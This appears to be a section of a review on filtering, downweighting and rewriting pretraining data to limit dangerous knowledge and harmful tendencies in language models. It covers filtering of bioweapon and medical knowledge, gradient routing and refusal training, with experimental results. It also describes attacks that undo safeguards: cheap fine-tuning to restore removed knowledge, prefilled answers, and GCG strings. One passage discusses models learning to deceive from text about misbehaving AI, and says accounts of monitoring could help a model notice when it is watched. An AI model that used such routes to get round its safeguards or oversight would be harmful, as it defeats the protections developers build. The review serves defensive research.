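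The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on subjects related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, so they made two harder versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model, but not quite as low as models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful subjects. The other version measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

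However, the filter was well matched to the benchmark, because the terms on its word list came from documents that WMDP's creators had collected on the same subjects as their questions. A developer who has to guess what an attacker will ask may do less well.

Filtering withstood further training much better than circuit breaking did. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of training on the forbidden subject. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of such training. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

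Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put a relevant passage in its prompt. The researchers note that someone who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. A company that runs its own model could even benefit from the model's ability to use information in its prompt, by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

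They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the threat-related documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

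Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data with equal numbers of examples. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this cut the advantage over chance by a third. Scores for general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

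The effect is real but small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model knew little about the subject. The filtered model also kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage. Some of what remained may come from general science that the filter kept on purpose, and some from documents it missed.

Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents. A prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The small model worked better alone than when the large one checked the documents it flagged. The combined filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons.

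In the earlier worked example, a second classifier restored most of the harmless documents, with a modest tradeoff. Here it apparently restored the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones the large model had handled well. Developers should therefore test a second classifier on documents the first one has flagged.

### Deleting words instead of documents

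A cookery page may contain one paragraph on food poisoning, and a history of war may contain a few sentences on nerve agents. A document filter has to keep or delete each document whole. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering individual tokens avoids this choice. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

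They needed a label for every token, so they began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count. This was too slow for an entire corpus, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" has different meanings in medical and computing articles.

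Rathi and Radford compared three ways to filter medical text from pretraining data. Document filtering deleted whole medical documents. Loss masking kept the documents but excluded their medical tokens from the training loss. Token removal also replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens impaired medical prediction as much as filtering documents did, but impaired biology prediction less.

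The gap grew in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally badly. For the largest model, the unfiltered equivalent needed about a thirtieth of the computation after document filtering and less than a seven-thousandth after token removal. In compute-optimal training, where the amount of text grows with the size of the model, computation rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, document filtering left a model of 1.8 billion parameters with the medical ability of an unfiltered one with 330 million, and token removal with that of one with about 21 million. The study included no model that small, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to be extrapolated, and the exact size of token removal's clear advantage is less certain.

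The filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not affect other subjects. It also made the largest model's free-form answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct, according to a judge model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Such a model is of little use to someone who wants medical knowledge, but it may still answer confidently, so a developer also has to teach it when to decline.

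### What labelling errors do

The token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, the error rate becomes

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the labels were already poor.

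A developer with a weak classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text along with much harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In models with up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters helped compensate for weak classifiers, but they also reduced performance on everything else.

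Token classifiers also worked well with rough labels. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole documents and gave every token its document's label, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. This helps with subjects such as weapons, where experts can sort documents but are unlikely to have time to mark individual words.

### Recognising a subject the model never learned

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on their models' activations to tell medical tokens from others. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The filtered models did much worse, though, at telling neurology from infectious disease.

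The researchers then trained chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. On new questions, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer medical refusals than no filtering. The model with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

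Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish text that resembles its training data from unfamiliar text, which is easy. This doesn't work for toxicity, because hateful posts consist largely of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. The probe results fit this explanation, because neurology and infectious disease are both unfamiliar to a model trained on neither.

The explanation does not fully account for the failure of document filtering, which also removes most medical text. Perhaps the medical words scattered through the remaining documents make it harder for the model to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. If so, the result may not hold for real hazards. Medicine is a field with its own vocabulary, whereas a filter for a few dangerous techniques would leave the model familiar with nearly all the surrounding biology. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar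 might also refuse harmless questions about rare subjects, but the experiment did not test this.

### How cheaply training restores the knowledge

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Restoring their largest models to the unfiltered model's performance on medical text took 1.5 times as much training text after document filtering as after RMU, three times as much after loss masking and 13 times as much after token removal. Masking was easier to undo than removal, probably because a masked model still receives the medical words as context. Masking is therefore a poor choice for dangerous knowledge, even though it worked well for toxicity.

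The actual cost is hard to judge from these ratios and can be very low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured it for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. Such models help biologists predict how mutations change a protein, and developers usually release them openly. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

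Filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, especially the larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose by 0.196 without filtering but only by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. In models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) had nearly two thirds of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data).

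Training on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The researchers trained each model only once, and their tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Scale, a company that evaluates AI systems, describes a related problem in Evo 2, an open model of DNA. Evo 2's developers left out data on dangerous pathogens, but the model's hidden layers may still contain harmful knowledge that common techniques can recover.

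Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars in computing. That figure assumes the attacker already has suitable text. According to *Deep Ignorance*, WMDP's datasets and exams cost over 200,000 dollars to create, and text about real weapons would be harder to assemble than text about harmless proxies. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed data is hard to find elsewhere.

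### Training against the removed text

A developer can also use the deleted documents to push the model away from the subject, which amounts to a negative weight. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They deleted the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus by tokens, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of those documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model's performance on such articles:

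| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | Filtering with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, the penalty multiplied the required text by 20, with little effect on general performance and some loss of performance on biology. But the resulting two million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. An attacker who can collect 100,000 tokens of medical text can probably collect two million. The penalty would matter more for subjects with little existing text.

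Classifier errors also do more harm with this method. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the model still learns the contents of any dangerous document the classifier misses, and the penalty helps only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it is applied to. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the model loses it as training data and may also learn to predict it badly.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

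Gradient routing keeps the dangerous text in training but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that they call selective gradient masking. It sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | What happens in training |
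|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | The whole model reads it, but only the reserved parameters change |
| Clearly harmless | The reserved parameters are switched off, and the rest of the model learns |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | The whole model reads it and learns from it |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method's main attraction is that this also removes much of what the model learned from dangerous documents the classifier missed. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in the subject, they absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents about it.

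Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the model. With filtering, every missed document has its full effect. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

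They then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, gradient masking removed more of this knowledge than either of two filters. It was also as resistant to further training as the stricter filter, which deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology. With gradient masking, the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

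Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module gave roughly the same result as training a separate model without that subject, with about a fifth of the total training compute. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, or delete it before releasing the model's weights. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text. They did not include the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and that training might weaken the separation.

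### Would a small weight be enough?

Experiments with imperfect filters provide indirect evidence about downweighting. A filter that misses a random 1% of dangerous documents leaves the same corpus as sampling all of them with a weight of 0.01. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out Spanish stories but let a small share through, the model's grasp of Spanish improved quickly. Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, so their filter caught only half of the dangerous text. The filtered model predicted text on the dangerous subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. Halving the exposure therefore achieved little, although some of that performance reflects general language skills that the model would have learned anyway.

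Neither experiment tests downweighting dangerous facts. A model can learn the regular patterns of Spanish from any sample of Spanish text, while a particular procedure may appear in only a few documents. Real classifiers also tend to miss unusual documents rather than random ones, and the unusual ones might contain either more or less dangerous information than the rest.

The retraining experiments allow another rough estimate. They show how much text a filtered model needed to catch up, which one can compare with the amount the filter removed:

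| Study | Text removed | Text needed to catch up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | about 47 billion tokens | up to 305 million | 0.6% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | about 4 billion | 100,000 | 0.0025% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | about 15 billion | up to 1.4 billion | 9% |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | about 140 million | 85 million | 62% |

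The amounts removed are calculated by assuming that flagged documents are of average length, and the row for Shilov and colleagues uses the filter that deleted only biology. In the first three studies, a weight of 0.1 would have left more text in the corpus than the model later needed to catch up, but in the fourth it would have left much less. The ratios differ so widely partly because the studies define catching up differently. A model can quickly match another's predictions on medical articles by picking up the articles' style, without learning much medicine.

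The comparison probably exaggerates the risk. Retraining concentrates the text at the end of training, when it has the most influence, whereas downweighting spreads the same amount over the whole run. Much of what these filters removed was also not dangerous, especially in *Deep Ignorance*, where the word list was designed to remove too much. Even so, a developer would need good evidence before trusting a weight of 0.1, or even 0.01, to keep widely documented knowledge out of a large model.

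A fixed weight becomes even riskier with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning work by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a weight of 0.01 that is safe in a small corpus will let through too many documents in one a hundred times larger. Filters have been found to become more effective with scale in the sense that unfiltered models improve faster than filtered ones, but the filtered models can still improve in absolute terms, as the filtered protein models did on viral mutations.

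How widely a fact is documented matters as well. If a developer samples each document once with probability w, and n documents describe a procedure, the chance that at least one of them stays in the corpus is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

If each document is sampled with a weight of 0.01, the chance that at least one is included in training is 1% for a procedure described in one document and 99% for a procedure described in 500. A small weight therefore works best for facts that appear in very few documents. If the developer can find those documents, deleting them removes the remaining risk and very little training data. For facts that appear in hundreds of documents, sampling at this weight offers little protection.

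## Refusal after filtered pretraining

A model that never learned a dangerous procedure may still try to answer a request for it. *Safety Pretraining*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most detailed evidence on how pretraining data affects this willingness. It combined deletion with rewriting, examples of refusal and warning tags. Later studies have tested when to add such text, and whether deletion reduces knowledge more effectively than habits such as compliance. They all compared deletion with full exposure or with related methods, and none gave harmful text a fractional weight.

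### Grading and rewriting harmful pages

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. They graded each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers. Using the higher grade catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. One language model they tried as a grader gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and exposure to radiation.

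The researchers left pages graded 0 unchanged. They had a small language model rewrite pages graded 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain the danger, which produced over 100 billion tokens. For example, a page showing a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about lynching and racism. Pages graded 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles with moral lessons, so that the reasoning would also appear outside conversations.

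One version of the model also trained on harmful passages with copies of a warning marker inserted at random positions, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. A guided decoding method called SafeBeam uses this marker. As the model writes, it keeps several candidate continuations and estimates how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half in which the marker is most likely and continues with the most probable of the remaining candidates.

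### What each kind of text added

After pretraining, the models went through nearly identical safety tuning on ordinary conversations and on harmful requests paired with suitable responses. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, which has nothing to do with safety. Finally, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. *Safety Pretraining* gives these results, with each row below the second adding to the row above:

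| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average score on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All grades, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Grade 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning markers and guided decoding | about 8% | not given |

The paper is inconsistent about moral education. Its first version gives 20.0% in the text but 23.0% in two figures, and the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version mentions only the overall drop from 38.8% to 8.4%. The text also credits moral education with the largest gain, but by either number it reduced the rate less than rewriting or refusal dialogues did.

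Deleting everything above grade 0 made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns cannot learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the model had become worse at recognising harmful requests, and chance differences between training runs could account for some of the five-point difference. Deletion did not noticeably reduce general ability, although the researchers had warned that it might remove useful facts.

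If downweighting gave a result between those of deletion and full exposure, it would improve on deletion by at most five points, the gap between the two, whereas rewriting improved on it by ten. Part of rewriting's advantage may come from the amount of new text it adds about harmful subjects. The refusal dialogues have a more direct advantage because they train the model in the behaviour that the test measures.

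The last row combines two changes, so it doesn't show how effective the markers are without guided decoding. The markers work better when introduced during pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, nearly four times as high.

### What safety tuning concealed

Immediately after safety tuning, the models looked almost equally safe:

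| Model | After pretraining | After safety tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewriting, refusals and moral education | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same, with markers and guided decoding | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The tests used plain harmful requests of the kind that safety tuning covers. Even the standard model learned to refuse nearly all of them, so the other two could do little better. A developer who ran only these tests might conclude that the pretraining data had made no difference.

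Fine-tuning on mathematics then undid most of the safety tuning, probably because safety tuning mainly changes the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues had found. Answers to mathematics problems begin by working on the problem, so training on them probably weakens the model's tendency to open with a refusal.

Each model returned to between 72% and 88% of its rate before safety tuning. The comparison is rough because the first column measures how often a model completes the opening of a harmful text, while the others measure answers to requests. But the ranking is the same in the first and last columns, which suggests that the later fine-tuning uncovered differences from pretraining. The researchers call the increase for their own models "marginal", but a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% of harmful requests answered is substantial, even though those models were safer than the standard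 one.

*Deep Ignorance* reports less encouraging results from further tests on the released models. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. The models were also vulnerable to prompts that contain several examples of the behaviour an attacker wants.

### Did the models refuse too much?

*Safety Pretraining* tested for over-refusal by giving two models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful or concern controversial subjects. Another language model judged whether each answer was helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. The model with safety data in pretraining gave more helpful answers than the standard model, so the extra refusals in its training data did not make it refuse indiscriminately.

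This does not settle the question for guided decoding, which had no separate result in that test. The paper's introduction also reports a modest increase in over-refusal, although the results section reports none. Sam and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found in a follow-up study of timing that guided decoding slightly increased refusals of harmless requests when the model had trained with the markers from the beginning. The answers the model did give were more often helpful.

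### When to add the safety text

Sam and colleagues trained four models. Three received the same rewritten pages, dialogues, articles and markers, one from the start, one after 20% of the 600 billion training tokens and one after 60%. The latter two saw only safe text until then, and the fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

With ordinary decoding, the fourth model was the least safe after pretraining, and the models with a 20% or 60% start were the safest. Starting partway through also worked best after safety tuning, and a 20% start worked best after further fine-tuning on mathematics. With guided decoding, a 0% start worked best at all three stages, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker means. The exception was resistance to GCG, the automated search for strings that make a model comply. With guided decoding, models with a 20% or 60% start resisted GCG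 much better than those with a 0% start or those trained on safe text only. With ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference to GCG resistance.

A later start also means less safety text, since a model that starts at 60% trains on the new mixture for only 240 billion tokens. But the amount alone cannot explain the results, because more of this text did not always make the model safer. Timing hardly affected general ability. Average benchmark scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model with the earliest start scored highest.

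The poor result for safe text alone agrees with the earlier ablation, but the two studies share researchers, data and safety grades, so the evidence is not fully independent. These results suggest that, for ordinary decoding, a developer can start with safe text only, provided that explanations of harm and examples of refusal follow later.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Deleting text worked much better against biological knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* than against compliance with harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that the result depends on whether the developer wants to remove knowledge or a tendency. In its account, knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so deleting those documents can remove it. A model can show tendencies such as toxicity, attempting to comply with harmful requests or following a set of principles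 without any precise knowledge, and may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

The two parts of the hypothesis concern different steps towards a harmful answer:

P(correct harmful answer) = P(model tries to answer) × P(answer is correct, given that it tries)

Suppose that deletion raises the probability that the model tries to comply from 38.8% to 43.8%, as in the ablation, and, for illustration, that it lowers the probability that an attempt is correct from 50% to 5%. The chance of a correct harmful answer falls from 19.4% to 2.2%, even though the model refuses less often. There is little to get wrong in an insult, so attempts nearly always succeed and the result depends almost entirely on whether the model tries. Tests of attempted compliance and tests of knowledge can therefore rank the same two models differently.

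In *Safety Pretraining*, deletion did not make the model refuse more, which fits the hypothesis's claim about tendencies. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment fits the claim about knowledge, since filtering greatly reduced what their models knew about medicine. However, removing medical tokens also made their model better at refusing medical questions, and the hypothesis does not predict this change in tendency.

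These results conflict less than they appear to. *Safety Pretraining* deleted whole pages, the method that did worst in the medical refusal test. Harmful requests, from fraud to harassment, mostly lack the unfamiliar vocabulary that may have helped the medical model refuse. Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse questions on the subject they had removed, and did not fine-tune them on something else before the test. It is unknown whether the advantage of token removal would persist after fine-tuning on harmless data.

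The toxicity results only partly support the hypothesis. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved toxic generation, so deleting text can clearly weaken a tendency in a model that has only been pretrained. The hypothesis would be more accurate if it said that deletion lowers the rate of toxic output without making the model reliably refuse or resist an attacker. The experiment that added 4chan posts is consistent with this version, since exposure to the posts made models more toxic at first but easier to detoxify.

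Other abilities are hard to classify, so the distinction gives a developer little guidance on whether deleting data will work for them. Hacking depends on particular facts about software but also on general programming ability, which may explain why removing security data lowered the score of Moonshot's model only modestly. Writing a convincing fraudulent email requires little specialised knowledge, but examples could still help a model do it better.

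### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model may also infer dangerous knowledge from facts that the developer had good reason to keep. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens describing which drugs cause which outcomes. Some statements went from drug to outcome, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", and others went from outcome to drug. The researchers counted a statement as harmful only if it started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug that causes it. Warnings about side effects counted as harmless because a patient might need them.

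The model trained without the harmful statements could still answer harmful questions. All the models refused direct requests after safety tuning. But when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the filtered model gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43.2% of the time. It had learned the side effects from the permitted statements, had learned the reverse form of question from examples about safe outcomes, and could combine the two.

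Rewriting did worse, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. The rewritten statements called the outcome dangerous but still contained the fact. *Safety Pretraining* aimed to change the model's behaviour, and keeping the facts did no obvious damage there. When knowledge is dangerous in itself, though, a developer cannot rely on a warning to make it safe to teach.

A stricter filter deleted every statement about a dangerous outcome, including side effects. It reduced both attack rates almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. This complicates the division between knowledge and tendencies, because the model could learn precise knowledge without reading it in the form the developer wanted to remove. Real weapons procedures usually involve more than reversing a known relation, so this simple world probably makes them look easier to infer than they are.

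Li, Tang and colleagues instead keep the text and train the model to judge it. After every passage of up to about 100 words, a small classifier adds the verdict "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. An end-of-document marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Unlike the randomly placed markers in *Safety Pretraining*, each verdict follows the passage it describes. In the artificial world, this method reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

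The researchers then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text, with verdicts either in both pretraining and fine-tuning or in fine-tuning alone. Adding verdicts to pretraining raised the share of unsafe answers that the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, while the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. The advantage of adding them to pretraining narrowed in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters tested, because models trained with verdicts only in fine-tuning improved quickly with size.

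The method resisted fine-tuning attacks only when the company could mix a few of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. With both safeguards, the attack success rate was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. The verdicts therefore give little protection to an open-weight model, because the company can't enforce either safeguard once it releases the weights.

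### Text about misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues did change one of a model's tendencies by removing most discussion of AI from its pretraining data. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people would learn to predict that an AI assistant deceives people, and would do so itself in that role. They used a word list to find discussion of AI in general and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000, or other non-human characters. The list flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main pretraining stage, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

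The filtered model made fewer bad choices on the main questions and also on a separate set taken from textbooks, where the rate before post-training fell from 40% to 22%. This counts against the claim that deletion works only for removing knowledge. One possible explanation is that the deleted documents describe how an AI assistant behaves, so a model learns from them partly about its own role, which a forum insult would not teach it. The test measures only an inclination, because models chose between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a deception.

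Adding good examples worked best on the main questions. It also reduced bad choices on the textbook questions to 6%, although the researchers had written no examples to match those. But it lowered scores on seven general benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Like the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*, the good examples came with explanations.

A developer can use this method without restarting pretraining. Adding the good examples only in the final 1% of training gave results within two percentage points of adding them throughout, measured after post-training. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that safety text can be added partway through training.

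Even so, Tice and colleagues see a place for deletion. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a badly behaved model work out when someone is watching. Good examples would not remove that knowledge, so a developer might use them and also delete a narrow set of documents.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Deletion can also fail later in training, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The model often picks up an unwanted behaviour even after the examples that show it are deleted. Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose seven hypotheses for this in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* One is simple generalisation, in which the remaining examples still teach the behaviour indirectly. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's answers picks up some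 of its traits even though the answers do not visibly show them. Others concern the mix of prompts and persona selection, in which fine-tuning brings out a character the model already learned in pretraining.

Not all of these explanations apply to filtering web pages. Subliminal learning depends on text written by another model, which is common in fine-tuning data and rarer in older web text. Generalisation applies to both pretraining and fine-tuning, as the artificial world of drugs shows. If persona selection is the cause, the remedy may lie in pretraining, because deleting fine-tuning examples would not remove the character.

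For an earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same team applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had otherwise only been pretrained. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together seemed to produce most of the safety-related behaviour they measured, with reinforcement learning contributing less. Google DeepMind cautions that this may not be true of other model families or future versions of Gemini.

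## Testing the choice before the full training run

Most of the experiments described so far changed something else along with the weight on flagged text, so they give a developer limited help in choosing that weight. A better guide is to train a set of smaller models that differ only in how much weight the flagged text gets in training.

### One corpus, six treatments

Suppose each test run can last 100 billion tokens and a classifier flags 5% of the corpus. The developer scores the corpus once and uses the same scores in every run. Five runs sample the flagged documents at weights of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0. A sixth keeps all of them but masks the loss on their flagged sentences. Fresh unflagged text replaces whatever a run leaves out, so every model reads 100 billion tokens:

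| Treatment | Flagged text, billions of tokens | Fresh text, billions of tokens | Harmful text the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Weight 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 55% |
| Weight 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 28% |
| Weight 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 14.5% |
| Weight 0 | 0 | 5 | 10% |
| Loss masking | 5 | 0 | 10% |

The last column assumes that the classifier catches 90% of harmful text, so the other 10% stays at full weight in every run. The two lowest weights therefore leave similar amounts of harmful text, and their results will probably be hard to tell apart.

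The fresh text should come from the same sources and period as the text it replaces. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on test data older or newer than their pretraining text, and that fine-tuning did not make up the difference. If the replacements came from a newer crawl, the models trained with the lowest weights on objectionable text might recognise recent slang only because their data was newer.

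The model trained with masking also learns from the harmless sentences in flagged documents, which deletion removes. A seventh run that keeps only those sentences from the flagged documents would show how much they contribute. The developer then gives all the models the same post-training. The developer repeats each run with several random seeds and draws a new sample of flagged documents each time, because the result at a weight of 0.05 could otherwise depend on which 5% of them were kept.

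These controls address problems in earlier designs. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a constant amount of clean text, so their most toxic corpus was also 28% larger. *Deep Ignorance* kept training length the same by repeating some of the text left after filtering, so its filtered models were trained on slightly more repeated text. Wang and colleagues started from a nearly finished model, so their results may not hold for toxic text included from the start of training. *Safety Pretraining* added each treatment on top of the previous ones, so its results show the effect of adding refusal dialogues to rewritten pages, but not the effect of refusal dialogues alone.

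### What to measure

The developer compares each model with the one trained at full weight:

| Outcome | Test material | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Implicit insults, posts written to fool a classifier, and kinds of harm missing from the labelled examples | Scores hold up on plain insults but fall on these |
| Harmful output | No prompt, neutral prompts and hostile prompts, reported separately | The average improves but hostile prompts work as well as before |
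| Refusal | Harmful requests, both plain and disguised | The model answers more of them |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | The model refuses more of them |
| Dialects and groups | Harmless text in each dialect and about each group | Prediction errors, false alarms or refusals rise more for one group than for others |

The developer can check whether a model recognizes unfamiliar harms by fine-tuning it on labelled examples of racism and misogyny, then testing it on posts that mock disabled people. The labelled examples teach the model little about those posts, so the score depends more on pretraining.

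*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) measures toxicity separately for output with no prompt, output after toxic prompts, and output after non-toxic prompts. One of its measures is the probability of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts, which can hide an improvement on toxic prompts. For example, if the share of continuations that are toxic falls from 50% to 10%, that probability only falls from nearly 100% to 93%. The developer should also report the average rate. The classifier that grades the output should be different from the one that scored the corpus.

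A refusal rate also does not measure how harmful the answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that complied with a request for hate speech. One wrote something essentially harmless and the other something highly toxic, but the benchmark counted both as failures to refuse.

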